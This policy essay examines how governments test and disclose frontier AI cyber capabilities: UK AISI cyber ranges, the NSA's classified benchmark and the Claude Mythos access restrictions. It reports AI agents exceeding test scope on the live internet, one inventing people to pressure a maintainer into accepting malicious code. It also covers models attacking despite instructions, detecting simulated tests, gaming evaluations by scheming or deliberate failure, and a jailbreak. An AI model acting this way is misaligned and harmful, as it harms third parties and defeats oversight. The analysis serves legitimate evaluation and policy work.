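Pistillo and Stix wanted early reports of precursory capabilities because developers' existing disclosures came too late. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the model's risk scorecard until August, when officials could do little about anything alarming in it.

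Their scheme arranges these precursors in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own:

1. The model can reason about itself and about the people who can affect it.
2. It can reason that those people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs.
3. It can work out that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals.
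4. It can lie about its goals and capabilities.
5. It can do so under strong oversight, and finally game an evaluation without anyone noticing.

Developers would report each precursor to the national institute when they first found it. The institute could put a restrictive marking on a report and, close to the red line, classify it. It might then deal only with company staff who had clearances. Institutes in different countries would also warn one another if the recipient could keep the information safe. Pistillo and Stix suggest a marking for this, "REL TO AISI", modelled on the American labels that name the allies who may read a document.

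The scheme depends on models acquiring skills in a known order and slowly enough for someone to report each one. Cyber skills are improving so fast that a model could cross two zones between one test and the next. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that these skills were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The next models "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

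The scheme would also give the most protection to the results the public has most reason to care about. Pistillo and Stix deliberately left public transparency out of their paper, so this is more a gap than a mistake. An institute could receive early reports privately and publish its own findings after the model was released.

### Breaking into simulated networks

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two kinds of cyber task. The simpler kind involves finding and exploiting a weakness to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, and no model had completed any such task before April 2025.

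The harder kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, though it completed 22 steps on average. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

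OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next, and UK AISI kept building harder ranges:

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
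| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the results for the newer Mythos Preview, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the run counts for the two Astra models.

With ten runs each, a difference of one success can't show whether GPT-5.5 or the first Mythos Preview was better. The Last Ones also had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. UK AISI acknowledged both limitations and concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it initial access.

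UK AISI published the success rates, the computing budgets and a description of the range, but no transcripts. Outsiders couldn't repeat the Mythos test because Anthropic had not released the model to the public, but they could compare the institute's reports. UK AISI's later figures put Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had earlier reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5, but it may have changed the set of tasks since then.

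Zero Energy, whose results came out on 1 December 2026, has much stronger defences and no planted route in. UK AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The institute disclosed that a configuration error had let the models start further inside the network than intended. The range also had no human defenders, and the researchers had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into "any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A reader who saw only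 the table could easily have concluded that AI had this ability.

### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

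According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten of the runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

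The institute admitted several mistakes. A faulty prompt had told some agents, in effect, that they couldn't solve the task without going outside its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and staff had been slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. The report's title refers to "unsanctioned agent behaviour", while Willison (2026), who writes a blog about software and AI, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

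UK AISI published the counts, the models' names, a timeline and descriptions of the worst actions, but withheld the identities of the people and the project involved. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosts the project, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. The removal protected other users, but it also took away evidence that outsiders could have examined.

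OpenAI agrees in its published account that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet, but the account is weak confirmation because it relies on UK AISI for what GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic published a separate analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. The best check will be a review by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, which is getting access to the transcripts.

In a follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They restarted the task in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include increasing evidence that he was real. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. When the notes also included instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.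 Five other models, from both companies, frequently attacked in situations where they said this would cause harm. The July incident was therefore not caused only by one faulty prompt, and outsiders could not have known that from the first report.

### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

The third publication, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 28 September 2026), tested whether OpenAI's model would do the same kind of thing. It used 100 invented scenarios and ran each five times. In each scenario, a model faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and it seemed to have internet access by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk.

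GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers then added a line to the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour, excluding anything not listed as in scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

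In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 percent of runs. It always got the same automated reply, to use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. This is a fault in the model, but it also shows the risk of running agents with a stock reply of this kind.

The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI relies on to block it, so the 29.2 percent figure does not describe ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra also often detected signs that its surroundings were simulated, and it might behave better or worse without such signs.

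OpenAI had reported on the same model first, in a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's risks) released on 3 September. For 25 days the public had only the company's version. In the card, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. The card also gave a UK AISI result, but put the malicious actions at no more than 12 percent, according to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. The difference may have an innocent explanation, because Souly and colleagues say they made the simulation more realistic after earlier tests. OpenAI's claim about scope could also be true for everyday programming but false for nearly impossible hacking tasks.

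The published report includes the method, the rates at each stage of an attack, five sample scenarios and short, hand-picked extracts of the model's reasoning. It leaves out the other 95 scenarios. Outsiders could write similar scenarios and test the public version of GPT-6 Astra, but they can't switch off its filters or read its full reasoning.

### Does publication help attackers?

A criminal can learn from these reports which models are best at hacking and roughly what an attack costs. He could find out much of this by trying the models himself, and the versions he can buy have filters that the tested versions lacked. The reports describe the stages of an attack but don't include the code to carry one out. Inventing people to put pressure on a volunteer is an old trick, and volunteers are better off knowing that AI agents now use it.

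The sample scenarios are the most useful part for someone with bad intentions, because they show what sort of situation leads a model to misbehave. But they also let other researchers judge whether the test was fair, and publishing five of the 100 seems reasonable.

Withholding test results wouldn't gain much time either. In July 2026 UK AISI found that recent models with public weights matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders need the warning within that period, and there are too many of them to brief in secret. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which would have been hard to justify if the result had been kept secret.

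The British government faces a similar choice with its own software. It encourages departments to publish new source code, although attackers can read it too. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that this practice made a trial of AI for cyber defence easier, because published code had already passed a security review and departments could send it to AI companies with little further checking.

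Publishing test scenarios may harm the tests more than it harms security, because a model trained on a published scenario may recognise the next test. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. There is no evidence that earlier publications caused this, but the risk that models will recognise tests is a better reason for holding back 95 scenarios than the fear of criminals.

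### What the published reports can't settle

UK AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to be gentle with them. The 2026 record is fairly reassuring. Two months after the report on GPT-6 Astra, the institute published the Zero Energy results, for which it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so OpenAI had evidently not withdrawn access. But a company that refused access would face no penalty, and the public might not hear of it.

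Developers can also see and discuss findings before the public does, as Anthropic did during the investigation of Mythos 5. They often know things about their models that the testers don't, so they can catch mistakes, but they can also argue for milder wording. Readers can't tell whether a developer corrected a finding or softened it unless the institute publishes the developer's comments, or at least lists the changes it made in response.

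Since changing "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, the institute has published work on how chatbots inform voters, whether AI models flatter their users, and how much AI helps people at work. This record doesn't support the view of some critics that the new name was a sign the institute would neglect everything except national security. Its more prominent reports of 2026 are about cyberattacks, which were also the year's most prominent incidents.

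A harder objection to answer is that nobody outside UK AISI can count what it withholds. Its website lists what it has published, but not how many tests it has run. Ministers also see results before the public. The Prime Minister had the Zero Energy findings before they were published, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

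The clearest gap in the institute's published results is in biology and chemistry. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, of December 2025, found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That finding is about AI systems in general, and none of the posts UK AISI listed between January and November 2026 announces how much a particular new frontier model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The institute may have good reasons for publishing less here than on cyberattacks, since nobody can fix weaknesses in the human body the way they can fix software. But readers can't tell whether it tested the latest models and kept the results private, or didn't test them.

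## The NSA's classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

In 2026, UK AISI tested models' hacking skills and published its methods. The US government built a classified test of the same skills that year, which President Trump ordered on 2 June in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. He gave the deciding role to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as NIST.

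### What section 3 provides

Section 3 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it excludes a model that could help someone make nerve agents but couldn't break into a computer. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks in consultation with White House officials and NIST.

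The first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process (a standard way to score models on hacking tasks) and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House text then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to the choice of threshold. Commentators generally take it to mean that the director also decides which models exceed the threshold, and the order doesn't name anyone else to do this.

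The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners, not its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 31 October, the government could have it from 1 October, even if the public release came in December or didn't happen at all. The developer can attach conditions on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government uses the model, but the order doesn't specify the details.

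Section 3 also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights in court. The order therefore doesn't let the NSA demand a model, and it gives developers no way to appeal a designation.

The word "classified" appears only once in section 3, before "benchmarking process". The order doesn't require officials to hide the framework, which contains the rules for access, timing and partners.

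### Tester and customer

On 5 June Trump issued a related directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, to speed up the use of AI for national security. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The systems they adopt must be reliable, controllable and lawful. The NSA's AI Security Center is also to help developers protect their data centres and models, and this help could include joint testing.

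The NSA wants to use the same models that it assesses. It was already testing Anthropic's Mythos in May, according to Defense One (2026), which quoted one advocate who said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools. The New York Times later described two uses for Mythos: testing the defences of US military networks, and seeing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

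This gives the NSA an advantage as a tester. Its staff know what a serious attack looks like, and they have a practical reason to get the best performance out of a model, while a less motivated tester might stop at the first refusal. But the agency also has an interest in the result, because a designation gives it early access to the model and can delay everyone else's. I have seen no evidence that this interest has affected a decision, but the decisions are secret, so such evidence would be hard to find.

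Trump's officials had disagreed about who should do this work. Defense One reported in May that Commerce Department officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. The order was something of a compromise, because it gave the NSA's director the final say but required the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

### What happened after the order

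On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). They also withheld the testing metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). A White House official said only that the work had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

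The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He said there were many conversations with frontier developers, but he didn't name the developers or say whether any had let the NSA use an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model on the company's servers, installing a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests on classified networks.

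Kosiba's remarks therefore don't establish that the pre-release programme was running, and neither do the agency's experiments with Mythos, because they began before the order. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before its general release in July. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts this as part of an informal review process that took shape while officials were still writing the framework. None of these accounts includes a developer's statement that it submitted a model to the classified benchmark, or names a model that the director has designated.

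The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service points out that agencies must rely on existing appropriations, and that it isn't clear how much money the benchmark needs or which organisations should do the technical work. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy the chips that US spy agencies need to use the latest models fully, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). That is 900 times CAISI's present annual budget of $10 million. The report came ten days before Trump signed the order, and the agencies could use the chips for everyday work as well as for tests, so the $9 billion isn't a budget for the benchmark.

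### Does secrecy stop gaming?

The NSA has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because published questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. On a test of dangerous skills, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The model could solve a published hacking exercise from memory and then fail on a similar network it had never seen.

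Training to the threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has 100 tasks, a model becomes covered if it solves 60, and a developer's model solves 70. If the developer has a copy of the tasks, it can train the model to fail eleven of them and bring the score down to 59. The model would still be as useful to a criminal attacking real targets as it was when it solved 70.

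A developer that knew only the pass mark would find this much harder. It would have to guess the tasks or make the model worse at hacking in general. In the second case the threshold would have done some good, but the model would probably also be worse at finding and repairing flaws in customers' software, which customers pay for.

Developers also have less reason to cheat because the scheme is voluntary. A developer that doesn't want a designation can decline to submit its model. Those with the most reason to game the test want to say they took part in a government security review but don't want the delay. De Mooy thinks the government could encourage participation by letting companies advertise that their models had completed the review, which would also strengthen the motive to game the test.

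If the NSA sends its benchmark tasks to a model on a company's servers, the company could log them, so the agency needs a classified environment, a secure enclave or a steady supply of new tasks. Even if the tasks stay secret, a model may work out that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did in UK AISI's simulations.

Critics often compare the order with how governments test other products, which is a good argument for publishing the rules of the NSA's test but not its questions. In drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permitting, agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or experts can later review, according to Tech Policy Press. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, the Associated Press noted in its article about CAISI. Publishing the NSA's questions would be different, because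 designing a car to do well in a known crash test makes it safer in at least that kind of crash, while training a model to fail known hacking tasks doesn't make anyone safer.

### What could be public

Learner drivers know which manoeuvres the examiner may ask for and how many mistakes they can make, but they don't know the route. The NSA could divide up its benchmark in much the same way:

| Part of the assessment | What a developer could do with it | What outsiders could do with it |
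|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Train the model to fail them | Find faulty tasks |
| Exact pass mark | Aim just below it | Predict which models are covered |
| Skills tested and general method | Little without the tasks | Judge whether the test measures hacking ability |
| Overall error rates | Little | Judge how much to trust a result |
| Time limits, decision rules and appeals | Plan its release | Check whether officials kept to them |
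| Number of reviews and their outcomes | Little | See whether the process is being used |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the first row, and the tasks may themselves be hazardous if they contain working attacks. The case is less clear for the pass mark. I can't see how publishing the other rows would help anyone cheat, provided the NSA gives only overall error rates. A detailed breakdown could show which kinds of dangerous model the benchmark tends to miss.

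UK AISI's report on its Zero Energy range shows that a government can publish a lot about a cyber test. The institute described the network's defences, the models' starting position and goal, and the cost of a run, which had a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. It also listed the test's limitations. For example, the simulated company had no cloud services or real users, unlike most real companies. The NSA could publish the limitations of its own benchmark without publishing any of the tasks.

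De Mooy cites an older precedent, export controls. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds above which companies had to consider the rules, but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI, so that developers can predict before they finish training a model whether the government will want to review it.

Engineers choose the length of an encryption key, but they discover a model's hacking ability only after training it. One alternative is to count the computing operations used in training, which companies can calculate in advance. A previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But De Mooy warns that companies can stay just below a threshold, that better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, and that cheap further training can add skills without exceeding the threshold.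 She would therefore use a public number only to decide which models to examine, then test those models for dangerous skills.

The NSA would find it harder to measure its benchmark's error rates than to publish them. To learn how often the benchmark misses a dangerous model, the agency would need to know from other evidence, such as months of work by expert attackers, which models were dangerous. It would also need a good number of dangerous models, because a test that misses 20 percent of them still has about an 11 percent chance of catching ten out of ten (0.8 to the tenth power). The agency could easily believe that a fairly poor test was perfect, so it would help if someone else were able to point out the mistake.

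### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The NSA helps to write the benchmark, and its director decides which models exceed the threshold. Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects to this in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo dated 9 October 2026. Liu worries that no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Designating a harmless model would delay the developer and waste government money, while passing a dangerous one would allow its release without the extra protection. The developer would probably complain about the first mistake, but officials might learn of the second only after an attack.

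Liu also thinks the secrecy gives developers a reason not to take part, because they can't see what the NSA is testing or check whether it treats them the same way as their competitors. The law firm Ropes & Gray says in its client alert on the order that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that they had no chance to comment on the criteria, though they usually can with a federal standard. It also doubts that foreign companies will want to hand unreleased models to an American spy agency. Researchers without clearances might not be allowed to know whether the model they were training would qualify.

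A second test can help a great deal, but only if it differs enough from the first. The following example uses invented numbers.

> **Illustration.** One hundred dangerous models go through a test that misses 20 percent of them, so 20 get through. A second test has the same miss rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It misses 20 percent of those 20, so only 4 models get through both. In a second case, ten of the 100 models rely on a kind of attack that neither test includes. Each test still misses 20 models: these ten and ten of the other 90. If errors on the other 90 are independent, the chance that both tests miss any one of them is 1/9 × 1/9, which adds about one more model. The two tests together then miss about 11 models instead of 4. If both tests missed the same 20 models, the second would add nothing.

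A second test also produces more false alarms if one flag is enough for a designation. If each test wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models and the tests are independent, together they flag 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). An agency that adds a test therefore has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

### Outside assessors and what they would cost

Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres run the tests. These are nonprofit or university-run institutions that the government pays for technical work, and they already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. The memo suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers can't become important customers and put pressure on them.

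The agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer would give its model to one of the centres, whose staff would run the tests in a secure environment and keep complete logs. They would then send a classified report to the government with one of three findings: the model exceeds the threshold, it doesn't, or the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would make the final decision.

Liu models this on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a company's security but a government official decides whether to accept the risk. The logs would let an inspector or a congressional committee with clearances check later whether the director had ignored the evidence. The "undetermined" option lets testers admit that a test failed.

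But the centres would run the same benchmark that the NSA helped to write, so they would not provide the second, independent test in the illustration. They could catch a faulty set-up or a scoring error, and they might notice a bad task and complain about it, but they couldn't measure a kind of attack that the benchmark left out. The government would have to let them write their own tasks to get anything close to the improvement from 20 missed models to 4.

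The centres also aren't independent of the government. Agencies that have to carry out the order sponsor all four, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pay for the work. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but thinks they would still be a significant improvement on the current arrangement. I agree, mainly because the same office can currently make a mistake and then review it.

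The memo gives rough cost estimates, which also appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. This would pay for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year, at roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million each. The work would take 38 to 58 full-time staff, less than 1 percent of the total that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres. If the full amount isn't available, the department could start with a smaller one-year pilot.

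Most of this money would go on people and secure facilities. UK AISI's figure of $429 for a GPT-6 Astra run suggests that running the model is cheap by comparison. The median run took 42.6 hours, and testers with enough computers can do many runs at once, so the testing needn't take long.

Developers worry about the time taken by the other steps, such as agreeing terms, moving the model, checking odd results and getting several agencies to read the report. Liu accepts that another organisation would add to this time but doesn't say by how many days. The window is 30 days at most, so a week's delay would matter. Cleared staff would need to have the contracts and computers ready before the model arrived.

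Another option is to let CAISI run a separate test with its own tasks, which would be closer to the independent test in the illustration. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together. Liu doubts that CAISI could complete enough evaluations within 30 days on its current budget. That is a good reason to give CAISI more money, since even the high estimate for the research centres is small next to $9 billion for chips.

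Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have signed the administration's AI accord, a separate voluntary agreement. On 3 December the White House said that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are to monitor model safety, but the announcement does not give them access to the classified benchmark. They would also work for the companies they audit, which is the conflict of interest that Liu's proposal tries to avoid.

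### Who becomes a trusted partner

Early access under the order is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't specify who qualifies. By August about 100 organisations had access to advanced models through the informal process, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

Liu expects the choice to have commercial consequences, because a bank or security company with early access to the best model gets a head start on its competitors. Officials might favour companies they already know. CISA had this problem in 2021, when it set up a group for sharing cyber-threat information without publishing clear membership rules. The group's first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CISA's own advisory committee later told it to be more open about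 how to join.

Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing partners after public comment, at a cost of about $2.5 million. A partner would have to show what it needs the model for, protect it properly, record how it uses it, and bring a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage. An applicant could have a business relationship with the developer but couldn't be chosen because of it.

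The requirement to protect the model could exclude some of the organisations that most need help. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but few of them could guard a powerful hacking tool against a determined thief. The government could address this by letting a trusted partner scan their systems, so that they get the repairs without having to guard the model.

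There is some reason to keep the list of partners secret, because a spy might steal access to an unreleased model from any of them. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria, since it wouldn't help a spy to know, for example, that partners must keep logs.

### What the test doesn't reach

Participation is voluntary, and Just Security considers this the order's main flaw because developers can refuse to take part. According to the Congressional Research Service, dangerous models could also get through if the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the problem.

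The White House has also told developers that the programme will not include open-weight models, according to Defense One. The NSA can test these models once they are released, but by then the developer can't withdraw them. The reason for the exclusion may just be that early access for trusted partners makes little sense for a model everyone is about to get. It still leaves a large gap, because UK AISI found that open-weight models reached the cyber skills of closed ones within four to seven months.

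The scheme may become less voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure, particularly once their competitors have joined. The government also has stronger powers than those in the order, and it used export controls against Anthropic's models within weeks of the signing. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would have had that in mind.

De Mooy therefore wants the framework to set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law and gave their reasons. She also wants developers to receive a written explanation of any decision, with only the sensitive parts removed, and a right to appeal to a different authority. These protections would matter most to small companies, which can't rely on contacts in the White House.

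The Congressional Research Service sees a risk for participating companies in gathering so much sensitive material in one place. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attacks on it. If several developers answered, federal systems would hold a comparison of America's best hacking models that no single company has, along with information about threats and unrepaired flaws. That would make those systems an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The government could reduce the risk by leaving each model with its developer and deleting what it no longer needs, but a classified test normally has to run in a classified environment, so the NSA's secrecy rules make it more likely to collect the models.

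## Claude Mythos: secret test results and the restriction on foreign users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it thought the model's skill at finding software flaws made wide access too risky. In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing the two models that followed, but did not publish the evidence behind its decision. In the same weeks, a senator and an unnamed official gave different accounts of what a classified test of Mythos had found.

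### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos to selected organisations so that they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. The project started with 12 American technology and financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic had consulted security agencies. Anthropic publicly named only the first 12. A source told Axios in April that the NSA was one of the unnamed members. Axios also reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have access at that point.

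The White House influenced which organisations got access to Claude Mythos well before it used any legal power over the models. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that it rejected a plan to add about 70 organisations. It later approved a list of 111, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

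The longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A limited release gives defenders a head start, but here only the company and some officials knew who had been given that head start. A bank without access couldn't tell what it would have to do to get it.

### Two accounts of one test

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned the classified test at a banking committee hearing on 11 June. On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing.

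| | Senator Warner | The unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Identified vulnerabilities, but had not necessarily exploited them |
| How many systems | "Almost all of our classified systems" | No number |
| How fast | "Not in weeks but in hours" | Within hours, for finding the flaws |
| Basis for the claim | General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA, told him | Not stated |

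Both accounts could be true. The official said only that finding flaws within hours didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time, so it may have got in later. But Warner may also have misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that a US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. This could be the same official who spoke to the Associated Press, so the two reports may have a single source. Neither account specifies which version of Mythos the testers used, but it was probably Mythos Preview, because its successor had come out only two days before Warner spoke.

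After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, get past other defences and reach something valuable. In a hypothetical test, a model examines 20 systems and finds flaws in 18. It can exploit the flaws in six, but only two of those six can be attacked from outside the network. Officials could truthfully report either that 90 percent of the systems had flaws or that outsiders could break into 10 percent.

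The starting position matters too. A red team has permission to be there and may begin with an account on the network, while a foreign hacker would first have to reach a network that is normally cut off from the internet. It would also help to know how long skilled people need to break into the same systems. If a human team usually gets in within a day, the test is better evidence of how secure the networks are than of how capable Mythos is.

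People who believe Warner's account have good reason to keep Mythos away from almost everybody, while those who believe the official's account might want the government's red teams to use it more, because the teams would come away with a list of things to fix.

The NSA could have cleared this up with an unclassified summary that said whether Mythos started inside the networks and whether it got into any systems or only found flaws. Foreign intelligence services would have learned something about the state of American networks from it, but they had already heard worse from Warner. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Warner's version went uncorrected for days, and IBTimes UK used it as a headline, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

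### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection.

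Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. According to Digital Today, the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

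The two sides describe 12 June differently. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and used export controls as a last resort. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

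Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't say why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

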